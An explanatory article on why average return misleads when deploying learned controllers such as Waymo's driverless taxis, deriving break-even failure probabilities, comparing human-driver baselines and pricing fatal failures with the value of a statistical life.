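# Deploying learned controllers in safety-critical domains: why a good average return is not enough

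## How a good average return can hide a losing bet

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, rather than from rules an engineer wrote by hand, as in older controllers. Developers usually judge a learned controller by running it many times and averaging the scores. This works well for most purposes but badly in safety-critical domains such as driving or aviation, where one failure can outweigh all the successes. The average can look excellent until that failure occurs in a trial.

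Driverless taxis are the most familiar case. The American company Waymo runs such a service, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it trains the software, called the Waymo Driver. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software drives in a simulator, "receiving rewards or penalties based on its actions". Waymo also picks out awkward moments from real trips, generates better ways of handling them and trains the software on those. A separate layer of onboard software checks every path the learned part proposes.

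The rule by which a controller chooses an action in each situation is its policy. For the taxi, the policy takes in what the sensors show and gives out a path to follow. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one trip. At each step of an episode the controller collects a reward, a number that the designers attach to what just happened, and the return is the sum of those rewards over the episode:

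R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁

The same policy collects different returns on different runs because the starting conditions and the world's responses vary (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*). The expected return is the mean of R over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers estimate it with the average return, which is the mean over the episodes they actually ran. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "return" to mean the expected return.

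A catastrophic failure is an outcome whose harm outweighs the benefit of a very large number of successes, such as a taxi killing a pedestrian. The failure probability, p, is the chance of such an outcome per unit of operation. Any value of p has to come with its unit (a mile, a flight hour, an episode) and the conditions it applies to, because a value measured on dry city streets is no guide to a flooded highway. Developers call the conditions in which they intend a system to work its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day among these conditions.

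### A controller that loses nine points per episode

Take a controller that earns 1 for every successful episode and loses 1,000,000 for every catastrophic failure. It fails once in 100,000 episodes on average, so p = 0.00001 per episode. Leaving it switched off earns 0. Its expected return is the chance of success times the gain, minus the chance of failure times the loss:

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 0.99999 − 10 ≈ −9

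Over 100,000 episodes, the controller earns about 100,000 and loses about 1,000,000, for a net loss of about 900,000, or 9 per episode. It would break even at about one failure per million episodes, so it fails about ten times too often to be worth running.

Suppose the developers test the controller on 10,000 independent episodes. Each episode has a 0.99999 chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. If none fails, every episode returns 1 and the average return is exactly +1.

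| Failures in 10,000 episodes | Chance | Average return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 9.0% | about −99 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | about −199 or worse |

No result in the table is close to −9. The average is an unbiased estimate because the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, add up to −9. But a development team runs its test once, and nine times out of ten it gets the result in the top row.

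The usual error bar doesn't reveal the risk either. Testers normally judge how far to trust an average by how much the individual results vary. Here all 10,000 results are identical, so the textbook error bar has a width of zero. The true standard error is about 32 points, but testers could calculate it only if they already knew p.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) makes this argument with a self-driving car. In its example, a manufacturer decides that one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, and the manufacturer would do better not to deploy it. The paper notes that a sample average converges quickly to the true value when returns fall within a narrow range, but catastrophic failures make that range far wider.

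Uesato and colleagues tested a controller that had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. It let the humanoid fall about once in 110,000 episodes, which is very close to the failure rate in the toy example. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have about a 91% chance of containing no falls, which could give what they call "a false sense of safety".

### Where the mistake lies

Deploying the toy controller is a mistake, but we can't yet tell which kind. The reward may assign the wrong penalty to failure, the test sample may contain no failures, or the decision rule (here, "deploy if the expected return is positive") may be unsuitable for this case. Each problem needs a different fix, and people who argue about average returns often confuse them.

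Suppose the designers' reward subtracts 100 points for a failure when it should subtract 1,000,000. The expected return under that reward is 0.99999 − 0.001, or about +0.999. The developers could test for a billion episodes, correctly count thousands of failures, and still report a score just under +1. More testing wouldn't help, because it would only give them a more accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

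Designers choose rewards partly to make training work, so a reward can easily misstate how bad a failure would be. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, gives one point per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. After a fall, the controller loses only the points it would have gone on to collect. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty of 100 points for the first unsafe state when retraining CartPole controllers to be safer. That penalty is a sensible training signal, but it doesn't measure how much harm a fall would do if the pole were a patient in a robotic lift.

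If a failure never occurs during testing, the average return can mislead even when the reward function penalizes that failure correctly, as in the toy example. König and colleagues found a case of this with six CartPole controllers that had each averaged at least 490 points out of a possible 500. They ran a verifier, a program that tracks every state a controller could reach from any permitted starting position. It could not certify any of the six as safe for 200 steps, and for one of them it could prove safety for only 27 steps.

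The verifier slightly overestimates what a controller can reach, so some of its alarms could be false. The researchers also reproduced actual failures in two of the six controllers, which is better evidence. One of these controllers failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of including such a position.

CartPole's reward does register every fall, so the sampling hid these failures. But falls also barely change the expected return. Each one loses fewer than 500 points, so twelve in 100 million episodes lower the expected return by less than 0.0001. Even a developer who knew the exact expected return would have seen a nearly perfect controller. If a fall were truly catastrophic, the developer would have to fix both the sampling and the penalty, because finding the twelve bad positions would not change the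 deployment decision until someone also corrected the penalty.

Tests that miss failures also make comparisons between controllers unreliable. Uesato and colleagues used random testing to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, taken from different points in its training. After 500,000 episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so the test could not distinguish them, although their real failure rates differed.

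Using the wrong loss for a failure, or missing the failure altogether, is an error in applying expected value, not an objection to it. With the true loss and the true p, the expected value is −9, so anyone who goes by it will leave the controller switched off. Expected value does take the disaster into account, since in the toy calculation it contributes a loss of 10, against a gain of barely 1.

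The rule faces a real objection in a different example, where the engineers improve the controller until it fails once in 2,000,000 episodes. The expected return is now about +0.5, which favours deployment. Even if the loss is priced correctly and everyone knows p, a small firm with 500,000 in reserve might still refuse. Over a million episodes it faces about a 39% chance of at least one failure, and an early one would bankrupt it before it had earned enough to cover the loss. The firm's arithmetic is correct, but it rejects a rule that treats a loss it cannot survive as just a large negative number.

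García and Fernández call the expected-value rule "risk-neutral" because it doesn't account for how widely returns vary around the mean. In an example they take from earlier work by Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while the other always returns 310, leaving aside a small term that both policies share. The first policy is better under the risk-neutral rule, but many people would give up one point of expected return to avoid the risk of getting only 44.

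Tetteh and Fleming make a similar complaint about safety limits that apply to an average. Suppose each episode has a cost for unsafe behaviour, and the limit on mean cost is 25. A policy that costs 0 in ninety episodes and 100 in the other ten has a mean of 10, so it passes, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. In their own tests on one simulated navigation task, a standard training method produced controllers with a mean cost of 19, while the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Measuring the mean more accurately would not answer their complaint, because they object to relying on the mean.

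König and colleagues argue for a much stricter rule, that no probabilistic guarantee is enough in safety-critical domains and a deployed policy needs a formal proof. Taken literally, this forbids the toy controller at any p above zero, however much good it would do. They acknowledge that a proof holds only for a mathematical model of the environment and a limited number of steps. The policy could still fail after those steps or where the model is wrong, and a road is harder to model than a cart and a pole.

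### Why training makes this harder

Tests can miss rare failures in hand-written controllers in the same way. But an engineer who wrote a rule about standing water can reread it and work out what the car will do at a flooded junction. A learned controller consists of a very large set of numbers, and an engineer can rarely tell from reading them what it will do with an input unlike any it has received before. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is hard to understand how a system makes decisions when one network turns raw camera images directly into steering, and gives this as a reason for its separate checking layer. It also says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

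One of Waymo's safety recalls shows this in practice. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's interim remedy was to shrink the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

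Problems at roadworks have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven Waymo cars that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on a single day in May. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated it in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, and that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had used in August as an example of what its newer reasoning models help the car to understand.

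None of this makes the taxis a losing bet. The company recorded no collisions or injuries in the autumn freeway incidents, and it claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the natural baseline for a taxi. But a fleet with a good overall record can still have a failure mode that no one has discovered, and the record alone won't reveal it.

A further difficulty is that an update can change a controller after it has passed its tests. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its taxis stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The taxis had long had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The system then sometimes classed a waiting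 taxi as an obstruction to the school bus and moved it forward. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the change involved retraining. Ordinary software updates also cause such surprises, but engineers can at least compare the old and new versions of hand-written code line by line.

Retraining can improve safety while lowering the average return. When König and colleagues retrained their CartPole controllers on the situations that led to failure, the mean number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. They suspect the return fell because retraining used shorter episodes than scoring did. A developer who chose by average return would still have kept the earlier versions. Controllers with good average returns can also differ in how often they fail. Among the five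 humanoid controllers that Uesato and colleagues tested, the failure rate ranged from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000.

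## Calculating the highest acceptable failure probability

The toy controller broke even at about one failure per million episodes because one failure cost as much as a million successes earned. The same reasoning gives a limit for any controller. Let b be the benefit of one successful unit of operation and C the cost of one catastrophic failure. The unit succeeds with probability 1 − p and earns b, or fails with probability p and loses C, so its expected value is

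(1 − p)b − pC

If leaving the controller switched off would earn nothing, deployment is worthwhile when this is above zero:

(1 − p)b > pC

b > p(b + C)

p < b/(b + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure probability, p*. Dividing the numerator and denominator by b gives p* = 1/(1 + C/b), so the limit depends only on the ratio C/b. A controller needs C/b successes to offset each failure, so it breaks even at one failure in every C/b + 1 units.

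| Cost ratio (C/b) | Exact limit, b/(b + C) | Shortcut, b/C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,001 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The approximation b/C is 10% too high when C/b is 10, and one part in a million too high when C/b is a million. It is accurate enough for catastrophic failures, so the remaining calculations here use it.

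The rule also has an exact form in odds, p/(1 − p) < b/C, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to the release of AI models. There, p is the chance that a model is unsafe, and b/C compares the harm of needlessly delaying a safe model with the harm of releasing an unsafe one. A regulator who thinks the unsafe release is 100 times worse should allow deployment only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. The same algebra applies because both decisions have two possible outcomes. The probabilities aren't interchangeable, though, because a 1% chance that a model is unsafe doesn't determine how often an unsafe model would do harm.

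### One accident against 100 million miles

Uesato and colleagues give a self-driving example in which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million faultless miles. The cost ratio is therefore 100 million, and the highest acceptable failure probability, p*, is 10⁻⁸ per mile.

The example doesn't use money, but any two dollar amounts in the same proportion give the same limit. Suppose each mile is worth $0.50 and an accident costs $50 million. At one accident per 100 million miles, accidents cost an average of $50 million ÷ 100 million = $0.50 a mile, so the car breaks even. A car that fails twice as often loses $0.50 a mile overall, and one that fails half as often gains $0.25.

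A limit on every at-fault accident would be far too strict. Waymo estimates on its safety data page that human drivers in its cities are involved in 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is 377 times the limit, and even if those drivers were at fault in only half of the crashes, their rate would still be nearly 200 times the limit. A price of $50 million makes more sense for an accident that kills someone, so from here on "failure" in the driving example means a death.

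### Changing the baseline

So far we have assumed that not deploying the controller has a value of zero. This is reasonable for a service that would otherwise not exist. But most people who can't get a driverless taxi still make the trip, usually in a car driven by a human, which also carries a risk of a fatal crash.

Let the human operator's failure probability be pH and the benefit of a human-operated unit bH. Using the shortcut, the controller is worth b − pC per unit and the human bH − pH·C. The controller is the better choice when

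b − pC > bH − pH·C

p < pH + (b − bH)/C

If the controller and the human provide equal benefit, the last term is zero and the controller has to fail less often than the human. If the controller provides more benefit, perhaps because nobody has to pay a driver, the formula allows it to fail somewhat more often. With an extra $0.20 of benefit per mile and a $50 million failure, it allows 0.4 more deaths per 100 million miles than the human causes. Some people will find it repugnant to trade deaths for cheaper rides, but b/C already includes that trade, and comparison with a human only makes it easier to see.

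The choice of baseline can decide whether a controller should be deployed. If a mile of driving is worth $0.50 and a death counts as a $50 million loss, human driving at an illustrative rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles gains $0.50 a mile and loses $0.60, so it too has a net loss. A driverless car with 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles has a net loss of $0.05 a mile, so it should not be deployed if the alternative is no driving. If it replaces human driving, however, it saves $0.05 a mile and should be deployed.

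Current American fatality rates are close to the limit. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, human driving loses $0.05 a mile, or about $170 billion over the year's 3.32 trillion miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which reduces the loss to $0.01 a mile. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter, at which human driving gains $0.005 a mile.

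That change of sign matters little. The first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year, and the result also depends on whose estimate is used. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the same half-year, which gives a loss of $0.06 a mile. Part of the gap between the estimates may come from definitions, as NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

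A mile is probably worth more than $0.50, or a death should be assigned a cost below $50 million, since hardly anyone would conclude from this result that the country should stop driving between April and December. A benefit of $0.55 or a cost of $45 million would make driving at the 2025 rate roughly break even. Choosing a defensible C is a separate problem.

### Which human, and which miles

A baseline is an estimate of what would happen without the controller, and it can be wrong. A national average is a poor estimate for any particular city. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. If each mile driven is worth $0.50 and each death is counted as a $50 million loss, driving has a net benefit of about $0.26 a mile in Rhode Island and a net loss of about $0.30 a mile in New Mexico.

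Waymo advises against using the national average human crash rate as a benchmark. Instead, it takes human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. On that basis, human drivers are involved in 0.10 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A controller with a rate of 0.2 in both cities would have about half the rate of human drivers in San Francisco but twice the rate of those in Phoenix.

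The average crash rate also includes crashes by people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, but it can't give that driver a crash rate per mile because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state. There is also no good public data on taxi drivers, whose work driverless taxis most obviously replace. If taxi drivers are safer than average, comparing the controller with the average driver overstates how safe it is relative to the drivers it would replace. The argument for using the average is that it measures the effect on current road safety, which is reasonable if the taxis draw their passengers from the whole population.

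The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Both comparisons favour the taxi by a wide margin, but a developer can't take pH from one count and p from the other.

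Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's taxis now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty taxi can still hit someone. If a passenger gets $0.50 of benefit per mile and half the miles are empty, the benefit per mile driven is $0.25, and the highest acceptable death rate, if the alternative is no service, drops to one death per 200 million miles.

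The same correction applies to the human baseline. Someone who drives their own car covers one mile for each mile of the trip, while the taxi covers about two. For the trip to be equally safe, the taxi's death rate per mile driven has to be half as high. The 2025 national rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so the taxi's limit is 0.55. A conventional taxi also drives some miles empty, so a comparison with one would need a smaller correction, perhaps none.

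### When failures differ in severity

A car can dent a bumper, break a leg or kill a family, and a single p and C can't cover all of these. With several kinds of failure, each with its own probability pᵢ and cost Cᵢ, the shortcut becomes

p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + … < b

A total budget of b per unit for all failures now replaces the single limit. When the baseline is a human, the controller's total failure cost must be less than the human's total plus b − bH.

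In *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, each run brings in $3.49 of revenue. The benchmark grades pedestrian injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Each percentage point in the contact rate adds $0.94 to the cost of a run if the injuries are minor (level 1), $6.67 if they are moderate (level 2) and $28.79 if they are serious (level 3). If nothing else went wrong, the robot would break even at a contact rate of 3.7% for minor injuries, 0.52% for moderate ones or 0.12% for serious ones.

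Each of those limits holds only if nothing else goes wrong, because each uses up the entire $3.49. A robot with injury rates of 1.5%, 0.2% and 0.03% is well inside each limit, but its injuries cost $1.41 + $1.33 + $0.86 = $3.60 a run, so it loses money. Ordinary mishaps come out of the same $3.49. Damage to property such as mailboxes and windows averages $116.25 per contact and would use up all the revenue at a contact rate of 3.0%, and spoiled food would do so at 9.8%. The benchmark also counts only what the operator earns and pays. A city deciding whether to allow the robots would want to include the customers' benefit and the pedestrians' full losses, and could reach a different limit for the same robot.

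We can do a similar calculation for driving with the crash rates on Waymo's data page. For illustration, this table uses invented costs of $2 million for a crash with a serious injury or death and $100,000 for a crash with a lesser injury.

| Crash severity | Human crashes per million miles | Human cost per mile | Waymo crashes per million miles | Waymo cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | $0.42 | 0.01 | $0.02 |
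| Lesser injury | 3.56 | $0.36 | 0.66 | $0.07 |
| Total | 3.77 | $0.78 | 0.67 | $0.09 |

Serious crashes account for most of the cost of human drivers' crashes, but for Waymo the lesser injuries cost about three times as much in total as the serious ones. At these prices, a limit on catastrophic failures alone would miss most of the cost of Waymo's crashes. The Waymo figure for serious crashes is much less certain than the others because it is based on only three crashes in 271 million miles.

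### Counting crashes, cars or people

The table's rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This can mislead at a benefit of $0.50 a mile, where the table again makes the expected losses from human driving seem larger than the benefit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

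Comparisons between a taxi fleet and human drivers should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A taxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has one crash per 100 fleet miles. The human figure is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, so counting crashes would make the taxi look twice as dangerous, although it crashed exactly as often as each of the human drivers did.

Using the same unit for the total cost of human driving counts a two-car crash twice. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If that also holds for crashes with injuries, correcting for the double counting lowers the cost of human driving in the table from $0.78 to about $0.43 a mile. That is enough to turn the bet from a loss into a win, with no change in prices or roads.

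The national statistics measure deaths per mile, which suits a C defined per death, but they count each death once across all drivers' miles. A taxi company that counts every death in its cars' crashes in full, including crashes with human-driven cars, will therefore look worse on this measure than an equally safe group of human drivers. As its fleet grows, more of its crashes will involve two of its own cars, so its deaths per mile will fall even if the driving stays the same. The national rate of 1.10 is therefore convenient for the break-even calculation but a rather harsh standard for a small fleet.

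### From one mile to a fleet

Uesato and colleagues imagine their car making many one-mile trips, so that a mile and an episode are the same thing. For longer units the limit has to be converted. If each mile carries the same independent failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m miles is

1 − (1 − p)^m

which is very close to m × p as long as that product is small. A five-mile trip at the limit of one failure per 100 million miles has a failure probability of 1 in 20 million. The benefit of the trip is also five times that of a mile, so converting both leaves the decision unchanged. Mixing them does not: a developer who compares a per-mile failure rate with a per-trip benefit of $2.50 will accept five times too many failures.

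Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and the total had reached 271 million by the end of June. That is about 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year at that pace. Stumpf, citing Semafor, reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Dividing 200 million miles by 4,000 cars gives some 50,000 miles per car per year, a rough figure because the fleet was growing throughout. The table shows what would happen if such cars failed exactly at the limit, and is not an estimate of Waymo's own failure rate.

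| Operation at one failure per 100 million miles | Miles | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car for a year | 50,000 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4,000 cars for a year | 200 million | 2 | 86% |
| 20,000 cars for a year | 1 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |
| All US driving in 2025 | 3.32 trillion | about 33,000 | certain |

A rate that seems negligible for one car means two deaths a year for the present fleet and ten for the planned one. Under the expected-value rule, the larger fleet is no worse, because its ten deaths cost $500 million and its billion miles are worth the same amount. Anyone who thinks ten deaths a year are more than ten times as bad for a company as one is arguing for risk aversion, which requires a different rule.

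This limit is different from a cap on the chance that the fleet has any failure at all, which gets stricter as the company adds cars. Suppose a board wants no more than a 1% chance of a fatal failure in a year. With 4,000 cars, that requires about one failure per 20 billion miles, and with 20,000 cars about one per 100 billion. The break-even limit is one per 100 million miles for either fleet.

The percentages also assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. One fault can show up many times at once, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on a single day in May. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures. If they always came in pairs, the 4,000 cars would still average two a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year would fall from 86% to 63%, and years with failures would have more of them on average.

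### If the cost is wrong by a factor of ten

When C is large, p* is inversely proportional to it, so if the true cost is ten times higher than the developers assumed, the limit is ten times lower. The limit rises in proportion to b, so a mistake in b matters just as much, but the benefit of a taxi ride is easier to price than a death.

Suppose the developers price a failure at $5 million when it really costs $50 million, and the car fails three times per 100 million miles. They would calculate a benefit of $0.50 a mile and an expected failure cost of $0.15, for a net gain of $0.35. The actual expected failure cost is $1.50 a mile, so the car does $1.00 of net harm per mile. Over 200 million miles a year, the company would report a net benefit of $70 million while doing $200 million of net harm. Overestimating the cost of a failure also does harm, though less visibly, because it keeps a worthwhile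 controller off the road.

How much the error matters depends on the baseline. This table gives the highest acceptable number of failures per 100 million miles, assuming a benefit of $0.50 per mile and the 2025 human rate of 1.10.

| Cost of a failure (C) | Limit against no service | Limit against a human, equal benefit | Limit against a human, $0.20 more benefit per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10 | 1.10 | 5.10 |
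| $50 million | 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| $500 million | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

When the alternative is no service, the limit varies by a factor of 100 from top to bottom. When the alternative is a human who provides equal benefit, the limit doesn't change, because C drops out of the formula. If the controller provides an extra $0.20 of benefit a mile, the limit varies by a factor of about 4.5 and approaches the human rate as C rises. A developer who has no idea what C should be can therefore still defend replacing the human with a controller that is safer and at least as useful. However, any error in pH carries over directly to the limit.

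The limit again depends partly on C if some of the trips are new. Suppose half of a taxi's miles replace human driving, the other half would not have happened otherwise, and all are equally useful. The limit is then halfway between the "no service" and "equal benefit" columns. At $500 million per failure, that is 0.6 failures per 100 million miles, or slightly more than half the human rate.

The formula breaks down when nobody can put an upper limit on C, because p* then falls to zero. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes software agents whose potential costs "appear unbounded". Their benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, while a single failure can delete a company's live database or leak its data. Taken literally, an unbounded cost would rule out any agent with a failure probability above zero. The paper recommends limiting the consequences of failure, which raises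 p*. An agent that saves $5 per task and could do $5 million of damage is acceptable only if it fails no more than about once in a million tasks. If a tested backup limits the damage to $5,000, the acceptable rate rises to about once in a thousand.

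## Putting a cost on a catastrophic failure

The driving examples used $50 million per death as an illustration, but a developer using the break-even formula needs a figure with some basis. The cost of a failure, C, has to cover deaths and injuries, property damage, legal claims, lost public trust and the service the operator can no longer provide.

Adding all of these up would count some losses twice. If a taxi breaks someone's leg and the company pays $200,000 in compensation, the payment only moves money from the company to the victim. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis should therefore count the injury and leave out the payment. The company's accountant would count the payment and leave out the injury.

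| Part of the cost | In the company's C | In society's C |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Only through claims, fines and insurance | In full |
| Damaged property | Its own vehicles, plus claims | In full |
| Compensation and fines | In full | Left out, because the money only changes hands |
| Lost public trust | Its own lost customers | Lost benefit to riders, including riders who avoid other companies' cars |
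| Lost future service | Lost profit | Lost benefit to riders and owners, minus what the alternatives provide |

Lost service can cost more than the crash itself. Suppose a regulator imposes a three-month suspension on a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and provides $0.50 of benefit a mile. The loss is $25 million if the passengers have no other way to travel. If they can switch to human drivers who provide $0.20 less benefit a mile, the loss is $10 million plus the cost of any extra crashes. A fleet five times as large would lose five times as much, so C grows with the fleet and the acceptable failure probability per mile falls. Only some failures lead to a suspension. If one in ten does, the expected loss per failure is a tenth of these amounts.

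### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on deaths when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death.

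The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, puts the current American value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. With a benefit of $0.50 a mile, the break-even limit becomes 3.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Human driving at the 2025 rate of 1.10 then costs about $0.16 a mile in deaths, so it no longer appears to cost more than it is worth, at least before adding the cost of injuries and damage.

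The figure started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to the department's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Inflation and rising incomes explain part of the increase since then, but the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011) says that the 2008 value of $5.8 million came from more recent research. A developer who used the 1993 value instead of the 2008 one would have accepted more than twice as many deaths per mile.

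A deeper objection is that richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk because they can afford to. The department raises its figure as real incomes rise. Applied across countries, this method would let a company run a more dangerous car in a poorer country. A single national value avoids this disparity within the United States, but it ignores real differences in what people want.

Regulators have disagreed about age too. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that it withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, and went back to one value for everyone. The choice would affect the estimated cost of failures for a taxi that was unusually bad at detecting small pedestrians.

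The $14.2 million figure measures how people trade money against small risks, and a taxi fleet imposes small risks on many people. People also object that nobody would accept that sum to be killed, which is true but is not what the figure measures. Using it is harder to justify for people who never agreed to the trade, such as pedestrians, who bear some of the risk but, unlike passengers, did not choose the ride and may not benefit from it.

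Any decision to deploy a car that will sometimes kill people implies a price on those deaths, even if nobody states it. The value of a statistical life is a reasonable starting point for the deaths in C, the cost of a catastrophic failure to society, but it doesn't cover all of C.

### How little a crash costs in published reward functions

A reward function also puts a cost on failure, even if its designers didn't intend it to. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out that cost for published research on training cars by reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They could analyse nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task.

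They estimated the return under each reward function for three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher than staying parked, though hardly anyone would choose a certain crash over leaving the car parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Excluding it leaves six of the eight functions for ordinary driving.

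The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0. Another reward function subtracts points whenever the car is below its target speed, so staying parked scores −3,711, while the same drive and crash scores about 175.

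These functions still give a completed trip the highest score, because a crash ends the episode and the controller earns no more points. A controller trained on them can therefore learn to avoid crashing. But the functions are useless for deciding whether to deploy it, since a car that crashed halfway through every trip would score better than no car at all.

For the two functions that did rank the parked car above the crash, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. This is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Isele and colleagues wrote one of these functions in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

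Success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

Crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

Parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

If q is the probability of success, the two choices are equal when

−1 = 0.8q − 10.1(1 − q)

q = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

So the function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. To convert this into a distance, Knox and colleagues counted the successful crossings for each crash and added half a crossing for the failed attempt:

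(0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km per crash

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Compared with staying parked, a success gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so the cost ratio is about 5. The manufacturer in Uesato and colleagues' example had a cost ratio of 100 million.

The result also depends on the time limit, which Knox and colleagues suspect researchers usually set to make training feasible. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view of the intersection. A car that never moves then scores −3. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, trying to cross scores better on average than staying put unless more than about one attempt in three ends in a crash. The reward function therefore tolerates more crashes when the view is blocked, even though crossing is then more dangerous.

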